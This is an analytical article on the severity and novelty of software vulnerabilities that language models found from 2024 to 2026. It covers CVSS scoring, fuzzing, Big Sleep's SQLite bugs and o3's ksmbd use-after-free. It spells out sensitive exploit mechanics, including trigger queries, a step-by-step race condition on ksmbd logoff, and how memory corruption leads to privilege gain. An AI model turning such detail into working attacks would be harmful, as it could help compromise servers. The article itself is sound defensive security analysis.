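# Severity and novelty of software vulnerabilities found by language models, 2024–2026

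## What makes a vulnerability severe, and what makes it new?

A software vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking over a server. Most bugs, such as one that garbles a date or misplaces a button, are of no use to an attacker. For decades people found vulnerabilities by reading code and running automated testing tools. Since 2024 they have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, equipped with tools for reading source code, running programs and testing suspected flaws. These systems have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux operating system, the Firefox browser and the SQLite database. At first the discoveries came one at a time, but AI developers later announced them by the hundreds and thousands.

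The importance of a vulnerability found by a language model depends on how much harm it could do and whether existing methods would have found it anyway. Both can be hard to judge. The finder, the software's maintainers (who decide whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability and fix it) and the agencies that publish ratings can disagree about the same flaw.

### From a bug to an attack

Take an invented game server, written in C, that stores eight scores for each player:

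```c
struct player {
    int is_admin;      /* 1 for administrators, 0 for everyone else */
    int scores[8];     /* one score for each of eight levels */
};

int set_score(struct player *p, int level, int value)
{
    if (level >= 8)
        return -1;               /* refuse levels that do not exist */
    p->scores[level] = value;    /* but level may be negative */
    return 0;
}
```

The programmer checked that `level` is not too large but forgot that it could be below zero. C does not check array indexes automatically, so a negative index makes the program write before the start of the array, in memory that holds something else. This is a memory-safety bug, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not.

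The mistake is visible in the function itself, but so far it is only a bug. If the rest of the server always rejects negative levels before calling `set_score`, the missing check does no harm. To establish that it is a vulnerability, someone has to show that a negative level sent from outside the server can reach the function.

If a player sends level −2,000,000,000, the server tries to write about eight billion bytes before the array, where it almost certainly has no memory allocated, and the operating system terminates the server. The player's message is a proof of concept, an input or script that shows a bug is real, often only by causing a crash. A crash has security consequences if a stranger can use it to bring down a server that other people rely on, but not if players can only crash the game on their own laptops.

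With level −2, the write lands four bytes before the start of the player's record, where the system often stores data it uses to manage memory. The server keeps running with corrupted data and may fail minutes later in unrelated code. To judge how severe this memory corruption is, an analyst has to work out how much control the attacker has over where the write lands and what it contains, and here the attacker chooses both.

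Level −1 with value 1 writes a 1 into `is_admin`, which makes the player an administrator without crashing anything. This is an exploit, a working attack that uses a vulnerability to gain something. Demonstrating it requires showing that the server accepts the message from an ordinary player, that other code relies on `is_admin`, and that the attack works on the version people run. Few real bugs are this easy to exploit, because the useful target is rarely right next to the array and modern systems randomize their memory layout to hinder such attacks.

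Even the exploit does not make the bug severe if only administrators can send score messages, because they gain no power they lacked. Software projects settle such questions in a threat model, which states which attackers and inputs the project defends against. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, access that an administrator has explicitly granted is not a breach, and a bug that permits one violation only after another has succeeded is merely a "weakness". According to the same documentation's *Security bugs*, most of the bugs that reach the kernel's security team are ordinary ones that reporters mislabelled because they were unaware of the threat model. In May 2026 the kernel developer Willy Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed additions to the kernel's reporting rules that set out which classes of bug need not be handled privately and the minimum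 an AI-assisted report must contain.

### How fuzzers and sanitizers find memory errors

The standard automated way to find bugs like the one in `set_score` is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. To fuzz a game server, a programmer must first write a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and feeds it to one part of the software. For the game, the harness might create a player, read four bytes as the level and four as the value, and call `set_score`. However long it runs, the fuzzer tests only the code that the harness reaches.

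Purely random inputs would reach little of the code in most programs, so modern fuzzers use feedback. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the documentation of a widely used fuzzer, describes the process. The fuzzer starts with a collection of sample inputs, called the corpus, and changes them at random. Instructions that the compiler adds to the program record which parts of the code each input reaches. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and changes it further.

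A toy program in the documentation crashes only on input that begins with the three characters "HI!". Blind guessing would hit the right three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input that begins with "H" because it reaches new code, then looks for the "I". In the sample run, the fuzzer reached new code at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and then triggered the crash.

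The same mechanism explains what fuzzers are bad at. A program that verifies a checksum rejects an input even when the checksum is nearly right, so almost every altered input fails early. LLVM gives the example of the PNG image format, which has a checksum on every chunk, and recommends a special test build with such obstacles disabled. Fuzzing also becomes inefficient when a program behaves differently on identical inputs, which makes bugs that depend on the timing of two simultaneous operations hard to find. An ordinary fuzzer relies on crashes to detect bugs, so it doesn't notice when a program returns the wrong answer without crashing.

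Memory corruption would often go undetected for that last reason, because a stray write may not crash the program immediately. Testers therefore fuzz a build that contains a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops the program and reports when a memory error or similar fault occurs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the best-known one, detects accesses outside the bounds of a block of memory, as well as use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. A program built with AddressSanitizer typically runs at half its normal speed.

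A sanitizer report is strong evidence of a memory error, so many automated bug-finding systems treat it as proof of success. It is much weaker evidence of a vulnerability. The harness may have passed a value that the real server would have rejected, or the input may come from someone already trusted under the threat model. In the game, AddressSanitizer would report the write at level −2, which might cause only a crash. Because `is_admin` and `scores` lie inside the same block of memory, it would miss the write at level −1, which makes the attacker an administrator.

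### Records, labels and scores

Someone therefore has to triage each report by checking that it is real, new and relevant to security, and deciding how severe it is. A report that passes is a true positive, but what that means depends heavily on whether the triage confirmed a crash or a vulnerability.

Confirmed vulnerabilities usually receive a CVE, a public identifier for one recorded vulnerability. Organisations called numbering authorities assign these identifiers, and if the software's supplier is a numbering authority, it normally decides first. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a bug with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. But an authority that has tried in good faith and still cannot decide whether a bug is a vulnerability should assign an identifier anyway, so a CVE is weak evidence that a flaw is serious. The rules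 also affect totals, because two mistakes that cause a security problem only in combination count as one vulnerability, and a flaw in shared code gets one identifier however many products contain it.

The CVE Program requires a record to name an affected product, describe the flaw, give its type or cause, and link to a public source. It does not list a severity score among these requirements. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) covers a Linux flaw that a researcher found with OpenAI's o3 model. The entry had a short description of a use-after-free, five links, and no score from NVD's own analysts.

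Where a number does appear, it usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that turns judgements about a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, defines the inputs to the base score in version 3.1 as follows:

| Input | Possible values and their weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
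| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.5 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | none 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each | high 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Scope | unchanged or changed; selects the formula |

Scope changes when the damage crosses a security boundary, for instance from a virtual machine to the computer that hosts it. The formula then runs:

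```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact         = 6.42 × ISS                                       scope unchanged
               = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15    scope changed

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score     = 0                                                if Impact ≤ 0
               = roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))          scope unchanged
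               = roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10)) scope changed
```

"Roundup" means rounding up to the next tenth. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

For the game server, assume that a player with an ordinary account can become an administrator over the network and then read, alter and shut down everything. ISS is 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915, which makes Impact 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.84. The sum rounds up to 8.8, a high. Other assumptions about the same missing check give other results:

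| Assumption | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A player with an account can crash the server and do nothing more | 6.5 | Medium |
| The bug is in the code that loads saved games; a victim opens a malicious file and the attacker gains full control | 7.8 | High |
| A player with an account gains full control | 8.8 | High |
| Anyone on the internet gains full control, with no account | 9.8 | Critical |

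Some of this is fact, such as whether the server asks for a login, but the impact values take judgement. FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Two competent analysts can disagree about that outcome when the only evidence is a crash with some memory corruption. One scores the crash and gets 6.5, while the other expects a skilled attacker to get further and gives it 8.8. Attack complexity also takes judgement, since "high" means that success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control.

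Scoring a flaw in a library, which is code that other programs include, takes more guesswork because the analyst cannot know how every program uses it. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) recommends scoring a library for the reasonable worst case. A flaw in an image library would then count as reachable over the network, even though the same flaw scores 0 in a product that never calls the faulty function. Many programs include SQLite, OpenSSL and FFmpeg, so a high score for a flaw in one of these libraries may apply to few of its users.

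The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. A committee at FIRST sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups by opinion, then had the consultancy Deloitte adjust the formula until its results matched those groups to within half a point.

Base scores usually come from whoever maintains the product. The finder often proposes a rating too, and may publish it before anyone else has checked it. Some maintainers use their own scale of low, medium, high and critical, so the same word may mean different things in two projects. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and used to score every CVE itself, even when the submitter had already done so. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped routinely adding a second score, so the submitter's score will more often be the only one.

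Outside scorers can be badly wrong. In late 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave a flaw in the data-transfer tool curl a CVSS score of 9.1, which is critical. Curl's maintainers, who refuse to use CVSS, had rated the flaw low. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that he asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3, and that within ninety minutes it changed the score to 3.4 without explanation (*CVSS is dead to us*, daniel.haxx.se, 2025).

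### Severity, exploitability and depth

Severity combines the harm a successful attack could do with how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. Exploitability usually means whether anyone can build a working attack, but the CVSS exploitability sub-score measures only the access and conditions an attack needs. CVSS accounts for whether exploit code exists only through an optional adjustment, which most publishers omit and which lowers the score by at most 9%. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 and no known exploit would still score 9.0 after the adjustment, within the critical range.

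Depth is a separate matter. A deep bug takes reasoning about distant code, rare states or timing to find, while a shallow one shows up in a local reading or a short fuzzing run. Depth has no place in the severity score, because FIRST instructs analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. The bug in `set_score` is about as shallow as bugs get, and it could still be critical. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read passwords and private keys out of servers' memory, is a real example. LLVM points to a tutorial on detecting it with a fuzzer in one second, though that requires the right harness, written by people who knew what they were looking for. Conversely, a bug in the game might require two players to disconnect at the same instant while a third saves, and do no more than lose a score. Finding it would take impressive reasoning,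 but its severity would be close to nil.

A vulnerability's age is a poor measure of how deeply hidden it was. According to daniel.haxx.se, curl had 161 recorded vulnerabilities at the end of 2024, and the median one had been in the code for just over seven years before it was fixed, even though the project is constantly tested and many people read its code. The estimated age can also be wrong. The flaw that CISA had scored at 9.1 was briefly thought to be the oldest in curl's history, at almost 25 years, until further investigation traced it to a much later change.

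### Three meanings of "new"

A new vulnerability usually means one that the maintainers did not know about. Security people call this a zero-day regardless of severity, so even a trivial flaw counts if nobody has reported it. A claim that a vulnerability is new is fairly easy to check against the project's records, though a private report from another finder or a fix that has not yet been released can disprove it.

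"New" can also mean a kind of flaw that nobody had seen before, which is rare. CVE records normally classify each flaw by a public catalogue of known types, and an index without a lower bound is a very old entry. The CVE Program allows for new types, and its examples include cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computers grew faster. Much productive bug-hunting is variant analysis, which means looking for unfixed bugs that resemble one already fixed. By design, it finds bugs of a familiar kind, though the maintainers may not know about them.

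The most important claim is that existing tools had failed to find the flaw. They may have failed because they could not detect it, but it may just as easily be that nobody had written a harness for that part of the code, or that the fuzzing build had the relevant feature switched off. In those cases, an engineer might have exposed the bug years earlier with an afternoon's work. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to run a fuzzer with a suitable harness for a fair amount of time and see whether it finds the flaw. How much Google's Big Sleep system improved on fuzzing when it found a bug in SQLite in 2024 depends on the result of that test.

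## Was Big Sleep's SQLite bug out of reach of fuzzers?

SQLite is a small database engine that other programs include as a library and control with SQL, the standard database query language. In early October 2024, an experimental AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory-safety bug in SQLite, and its developers fixed the bug the same day. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, built Big Sleep with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

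The team announced the discovery on 1 November, and IT Brew (2024) reported that Google considered it a first. Specifically, the team believed it was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown and exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. The word "exploitable" matters because Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had already found a less serious SQLite bug that year. That bug prompted Google to look for a more serious one in SQLite.

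### How the agent reached the bug

The team used variant analysis to look for bugs in SQLite because it believed current models do better with a concrete starting point than with an open-ended search. The researchers collected recent commits (recorded changes to the source code) and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developers' description and the changed lines, then asked it to search the current code for related problems that the change might not have fixed.

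The agent ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It could browse the source code, write test inputs and run SQLite on them in a debugger. The researchers gave it a debug build, which contains assertions, or checks that stop the program when one of the programmers' assumptions is false.

The successful run started from a commit that changed how SQLite handles WHERE conditions, which select the rows a query returns, for virtual tables, whose rows come from program code instead of stored data. The agent guessed that the old code had mixed up some index numbers and named two functions in SQLite's query planner as the likely place for a vulnerability. It then adapted a test that came with the commit and ran it. The test failed because it needed a virtual table for the scripting language Tcl, which Google's build did not include.

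So the agent searched the source code for a virtual table that the build did have, and settled on `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. It began writing queries that might trigger "incorrect constraint handling", a goal that the researchers themselves called quite vague. One of them crashed the program, though in neither of the functions that the agent had suspected. The crash was in `seriesBestIndex`, a part of `generate_series` that SQLite calls while planning a query on that table. Only then did the agent identify the actual mistake, and it wrote this query to trigger it:

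```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The query crashed the program as intended, and the agent's explanation was accurate enough that the researchers thought it almost ready to send to the developers.

The team compared this to how human researchers work, starting with one idea and ending up with a slightly different bug. That seems fair, but it also means the agent did not deduce the bug from the commit. It looked at virtual tables because of the commit, then tried a different table because the Tcl module was missing, and that table happened to be broken. Prior knowledge also helped, as in other runs the model often chose `generate_series` immediately, without checking which virtual tables were available.

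### What the negative index could do

SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0 and uses −1 to stand for the row identifier, a number that every row has. The function `seriesBestIndex` subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as an index into an array of seven integers. When a query has a condition on the row identifier, the result is −2. Simplified, the relevant lines are:

```c
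int aIdx[7];
/* ... for each condition i in the query: */
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - 1;     /* row identifier: -1 - 1 = -2 */
assert(iCol >= 0 && iCol <= 2);      /* a debug build stops here */
/* ... */
aIdx[iCol] = i;                      /* a release build writes here */
```

This is the same kind of mistake as the missing check in the game server's `set_score`. Release builds leave out assertions to run faster, so nothing in them would stop the write. It would land below the start of the array, on the stack, which holds the working data of the functions currently running. Security researchers call this a stack buffer underflow.

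The agent had demonstrated only a failed assertion. The researchers examined a release build and found that the bug overwrote the lower 32 bits of `pConstraint`, the pointer the loop uses to find the current condition. On its next pass, the loop would follow the damaged pointer. If an attacker could place data at the new address, the program would use that data as its own. The researchers therefore called the bug "likely exploitable", though the introduction to their announcement omitted "likely".

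The team established much more than a crash, since it knew what the write would damage and how the program would use it next. But it published no working exploit, and it noted that the effect depends on the compiler and its optimization settings. An attacker also has less control here than in the game server, because the value written is `i`, the position of the condition in the query. The attacker can put a small whole number into the pointer but not an address of their choice.

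Even a working exploit would have had few targets. According to SQLite's *The generate_series Table-Valued Function*, `generate_series` is an optional extension that comes with SQLite's command-line program. An application that includes only the standard SQLite library does not contain the faulty function. Anyone who can type queries into the command-line program usually has other ways to do harm on that computer, as SQLite's developers noted about an earlier bug in the same program. Their CVE list does not include Big Sleep's bug.

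The faulty code had never appeared in an official SQLite release, so almost no users were exposed when Big Sleep found the bug. The bug could have become a vulnerability for some users if the code had shipped.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

Years of fuzzing had not found the bug, even though a short, one-line query triggers the crash. Google Project Zero found that the usual fuzzers had never run the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, used a harness built without the `generate_series` extension, and another harness contained an older copy of `seriesBestIndex` that did not have the bug. A configuration for fuzzing the command-line program existed, but few people seemed to use it.

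To test whether a fuzzer could have found the bug, the team ran AFL, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer, on SQLite's command-line program. They followed SQLite's own instructions and checked that the sample inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours.

They then made the task easier, for example by adding the two words to the dictionary of SQL terms that AFL inserts into its inputs. AFL still appeared able to find the bug quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that caused the crash.

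The reason is that such fuzzers measure progress by whether an input reaches new code. In LLVM's "HI!" example, each correct letter does, so the fuzzer keeps that input. In SQLite, a harmless condition on the `stop` column and a dangerous one on the row identifier run the same lines of `seriesBestIndex`, and only the number in `iCol` differs. Once AFL has tried the harmless query, it gets no further signal from that function that it is getting closer to the bug.

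This is decent evidence that the bug was hard for AFL to find, but AFL is poorly suited to testing SQLite. It changes its inputs without knowing the rules of SQL, so SQLite rejects most of them as invalid before they reach any interesting code. The researchers acknowledged that AFL was not the best tool for the job. The run was also not very long, since 150 CPU-hours is about six days on one processor core, or less than two and a half hours on a machine with 64 cores.

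A fuzzer that builds valid SQL queries would probably have done much better. `generate_series` has four named columns and a row identifier. If someone had told the fuzzer to include the table and its row identifier, it would have hit the bug within a few tries by repeatedly picking one of those five at random and comparing it with a number. The team did not report trying such a fuzzer, but said that one designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

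The team also did not say how many commits the agent had examined or how many runs had failed before this one succeeded, so the 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing cannot show which method needed less compute.

The bug was new to SQLite's developers, but it was a familiar kind of flaw, a negative array index. Existing tools had missed it mainly because nobody had run them on the relevant code. They had also had little time to find it, because the mistake was too recent to have reached a release. A general-purpose fuzzer had difficulty finding the bug even when run on the right code, which suggests that Big Sleep added something in practice but does not show that fuzzing could not have found it.

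### The SQLite flaw that attackers were said to know

In July 2025, Google made a bolder claim about a second SQLite flaw. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical vulnerability previously known only to "threat actors". He said Google had predicted that attackers would soon use it and had stopped them. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

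The technical details came out in August, in an advisory that Coopersmith (2025) forwarded to a security mailing list in the post *SQLite*. The flaw affects aggregate queries, which calculate values such as sums and averages over many rows. SQLite gives each column in such a query an index and stores it in a 16-bit field with a maximum value of 32,767, so an index of 32,768 wraps around to −32,768. As in the 2024 bug, an assertion catches the negative index in debug builds, but release builds use it to read from outside an array and then write to the same place.

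This flaw was more serious than the first because it was in SQLite's core code and in versions people were using. In MITRE's public record *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), Google lists every version before 3.50.2 as affected, and Siemens lists several of its industrial products.

In its advisory, Google rated the flaw high severity and warned that an attacker might be able to run their own code. SQLite's developers mention only a read past the end of an array, and they stress that the attacker must first be able to inject SQL into the application. Google's account of the damage is more convincing because it traces an out-of-bounds write to a particular function.

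The developers are right, though, that most applications write their own SQL and do not accept it from strangers. An attacker would normally need a separate flaw in the application to get a malicious query into the database. The only exceptions the developers knew of were the Chrome and Safari browsers, which ran web pages' SQL inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain any damage.

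The published scores vary accordingly:

- Google gave the flaw 7.2, or high, under CVSS 4.0, a newer version of the formula. Its inputs assume a difficult attack by someone who already has limited access.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also shows 9.8, or critical, under the older version.
- Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) shows 7.7, but the Linux distributor gave the flaw only medium priority.

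The 9.8 score may fit the worst-case use of SQLite, but it overstates the danger to most programs that include it. Walker's description of the bug as "critical" also does not match Google's own score.

There is no independent evidence for Google's claim that an attack was imminent. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to give further technical details. The outlet could not establish how Google knew that attackers were about to use the flaw, and it found no reports of anyone ever exploiting an SQLite flaw in a real attack. In the CVE record, CISA notes a proof of concept but no active exploitation. The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence against the claim, because an attack that Google had prevented would leave much the same public record.

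Big Sleep's part in the discovery is also unclear. The MITRE record credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". *Google's Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that Google's threat intelligence team first noticed subtle signs of the attackers' plans, and the agent found the flaw afterwards. SecurityWeek could not learn what information the agent had received. Finding the flaw from a detailed clue would have been much easier than searching all of SQLite for it.

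If Google's account is right, attackers found the flaw before SQLite's developers did, by means Google has not described. The case would then be good evidence that Big Sleep can help defenders catch up with attackers, but poor evidence that it finds flaws that other methods cannot. Google's advisory did not include a fuzzing test like the one from 2024. A fuzzer that makes small changes to short queries would rarely produce one with more than 32,767 columns, though a fuzzer designed to test size limits might.

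### Big Sleep's later findings

In August 2025 Google published a list of 20 more vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in widely used open-source software, including the media library FFmpeg, the image editor ImageMagick and the Redis database. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that Google gave all 20 the same priority for fixing, P2, and rated their potential impact from low to high. Google withheld the details until the maintainers could fix the vulnerabilities.

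A Google spokesperson said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert checked it before Google reported it (Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*). At that point, Google had therefore judged the 20 to be true positives, but the maintainers had not yet confirmed them.

One FFmpeg flaw came from forgetting to reserve space for an added "/" character, so the program wrote one byte past the end of an array. openSUSE included the fix in its own FFmpeg package. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59730 FFmpeg* (2025) rates another flaw, a memory error in the decoder for an obscure animation format, as medium severity. The website It's FOSS reported that FFmpeg's maintainers publicly criticized Google over a Big Sleep report about code for a 1995 video game.

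The agent's browser findings affected more people, because browsers routinely process content from strangers. In August 2025 Google fixed an out-of-bounds write in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and rated it high severity (Paganini, 2025, *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI*). That November, Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, Safari's engine, that a malicious web page could use to crash the browser or corrupt its memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Another WebKit flaw in December, scored 4.3 or medium in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-46299*, could reveal some of an app's internal data.

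By 2026 Google was routinely using Big Sleep to catch bugs before release, as it had with the first SQLite bug. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and a companion system, CodeMender, check all changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026 these checks kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including one Google considered critical. Google also reported fixing 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, but it did not say how many Big Sleep had found. Other AI tools were also searching Chrome's code, and one found a flaw more than 13 years old.

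Google still fuzzes Chrome. Its security team says fuzzers remain especially effective at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact, or that can only be exploited through a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

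## How serious was the ksmbd flaw found with o3, and how much of the work was human?

Unlike Big Sleep, which could run SQLite and detect crashes, OpenAI's o3 model found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in May 2025 without running anything. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes sending the model source code as plain text and reading its replies. The model had no debugger, search tools or agent software.

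The flaw is in ksmbd, a file server that uses SMB, the protocol behind Windows shared folders. ksmbd runs inside the Linux kernel, so an attacker who takes control of it controls the whole machine.

### Two connections, one user record

When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session that contains a pointer to a record of the user. SMB 3 has a feature called multichannel, which lets a client spread one session over several network connections to move data faster (Orca Security explains it in its analysis of a later ksmbd flaw). Each extra connection "binds" to the existing session, and the server can work on requests from different connections at the same time.

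An attacker with an account could use this as follows:

1. Log in on connection 1, so that the server creates a session and a user record.
2. Open connection 2 and bind it to the same session.
3. Send a request on connection 2, such as writing to a file. A thread in the server starts work on it.
4. Log off on connection 1 while that work is still going on. A second thread releases the user record.
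5. The first thread then looks up the user and reads memory that the server has already released.

The relevant part of the logoff code, simplified, is:

```c
ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);        /* waits for this connection only */
/* ... mark the session as expired ... */
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);   /* releases the user record */
    sess->user = NULL;             /* clears the pointer, too late */
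}
```

Kernel code usually prevents this mistake by keeping a reference count of the threads using an object and freeing the object only when the count reaches zero. ksmbd kept a reference count for the session but not for the user record inside it.

The outcome depends on timing. If the first thread reads the pointer after the second has cleared it, the kernel tries to use an empty pointer, which o3's report classed as a denial of service. If the first thread reads the pointer slightly earlier, the kernel uses memory that has already been released (a use-after-free) and may now hold something else. An attacker who could choose what goes there might be able to corrupt the kernel's memory.

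### What weeks of fuzzing found

To trigger this bug, a fuzzer has to log in, bind a second connection, and send a request and a logoff that overlap by the right amount. As with the SQLite bug, code coverage helps little, because the two handlers run mostly the same lines whether or not they overlap. Even if the fuzzer happens to cause a crash, replaying the same messages may not reproduce it.

Fuzzing can still find bugs of this kind. The second part of *ksmbd* (2025), a series by the security company Doyensec, describes a long campaign with the kernel fuzzer syzkaller. The researchers wrote a grammar for SMB messages, bypassed the login check and ran the fuzzer on 20 virtual machines. After several weeks it stopped reaching new code. They then gave it recorded network traffic to work from, and it immediately triggered a use-after-free in the code that removes sessions.

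Doyensec reported 23 bugs in all, mostly use-after-frees and out-of-bounds memory accesses. Neither the logoff flaw nor Heelan's benchmark bug is among them, although the fuzzer reached about 70% of `smb2pdu.c`, the file that contains both. The fuzzer could not reach the benchmark bug because the researchers had left out Kerberos, the login system that bug depends on, but this does not explain why they missed the logoff flaw.

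The researchers doubted that a lack of parallelism had made them miss use-after-frees, because syzkaller sent some requests simultaneously. But they reused one authentication state, and they do not mention binding a second connection to a session. If the harness never bound one, it could not have found the logoff flaw. This campaign is better evidence than the 150 CPU-hours of AFL on SQLite because its fuzzer was built for the target, but it leaves the same doubt about whether the harness could have found the flaw.

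Human reviewers had also come close to finding the flaw. Developers had already fixed one race (a bug that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations) in the logoff command. According to ZeroPath, that fix made the server wait for requests on all of a session's connections before releasing its resources. In the code that Heelan tested, however, the wait covered only the connection logging off.

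### Heelan's experiment

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand, and when o3 came out, he tested it on the bugs he had already found. The one he chose as a benchmark, CVE-2025-37778, also involves the user record.

CVE-2025-37778 occurs when a client that is already logged in authenticates again through Kerberos. According to CERT.dk's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), the server releases the old user record and calls a function that should supply a new one. If that function returns without doing so, the server uses the old record. To find the bug, a reader has to work out how to reach the release, how to make the function fail to replace the record, and which code uses the old record afterwards. Heelan thought he could walk a colleague through the bug in ten minutes.

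For the first test, he gave o3 the code that handles a login request, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives and dispatches requests. This came to about 3,300 lines. He ran the same query 100 times with each model:

| Model | Runs that found the benchmark bug |
|---|---|
| o3 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 100 |

Heelan called this a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. The numbers are too small to be sure of that, since two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in five.

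His breakdown of the o3 results also does not quite add up. He lists 8 runs that found the bug, 66 that reported no bug and 28 false positives, a total of 102. One run can produce two reports, so he may have counted reports in the last group and runs in the others, but he does not explain the difference.

In the second test he gave o3 the handlers for every SMB command, about 12,000 lines, and again ran it 100 times. Only one run found the benchmark bug. While reading the other runs' output, he came across a report of a similar bug in the logoff command that he had not known about. This was CVE-2025-37899.

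Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50 "in this case". He gave no breakdown, but two useful answers in 100 runs would produce that figure. Some of the unhelpful runs may have reported nothing, so the ratio may not mean 50 false alarms for each real bug.

A success rate this low makes the result hard to repeat. If o3 had a 1% chance of finding the logoff flaw on each run, another 100 runs would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it.

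### What Heelan supplied

Heelan prepared the problem for o3 by choosing ksmbd as the target and explaining what the software does, how it is organised and which attackers it has to resist. In his instructions, which he published as *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he asked specifically for use-after-free bugs. He also told the model to check every condition on the path to a bug, and to report nothing rather than a hypothetical bug. Heelan had not tested whether these warnings helped, and he compared writing them to "saying a prayer".

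He also selected the code. In the first test he included code three levels deep because that was the depth needed to cover everything relevant to the benchmark bug. Someone who didn't know about the bug would have had no reason to stop there, so the 8% success rate somewhat overstates the model's ability. The second test was fairer because he included every command handler and could not have tailored the selection to a bug he didn't know about.

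Heelan then had to recognise a correct report among the wrong ones. One participant in the online discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB* pointed out that he was well placed to do this because he knew the code deeply. Heelan had used session binding to trigger an earlier ksmbd bug. A developer without that background might have dismissed the logoff report or spent days on the false ones.

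The model itself found the flaw. In its report, it named the function, explained why a second connection mattered, and identified both the missing reference count and the inadequate wait. Heelan had read much of this code and missed the flaw.

The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's own fix for the benchmark bug. He had proposed clearing the pointer after releasing the record, but the logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the pointer between the two steps. Some of o3's reports on the benchmark bug had pointed out this problem, while others had made the same mistake. The sample report that Heelan published as *o3_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt* recommends clearing the pointer, though it adds that postponing the release would be better. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) shows that the weakness in the first fix later received its own identifier.

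### How closely the two bugs resemble each other

A commenter on Heelan's post objected that language models do not reason about code. The commenter was not surprised that the new bug was "semantically related" to the one Heelan had been testing with, and argued that Heelan had made the discovery himself while reviewing false positives.

Heelan replied that he was not claiming that the model thinks like a human, and that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", a word he would also use for a fuzzer. He found it more useful to treat a model like a fuzzer, producing many samples, most of which may be wrong. He argued that it does not matter if 99% of them are nonsense, as long as there is a way to check them.

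That reply deals with the word "reasoning" but not with the resemblance between the bugs. Both are in the same file and release the same record through the same function. The fuzzing campaign had found a third bug involving that function. The third part of Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025) explains that missing locks let the server call the function twice on one user. Someone who knew about any of these bugs could have checked every other place that calls the function, and the logoff handler would have been an obvious one. This would have been variant analysis, as in Google's search for the SQLite bug.

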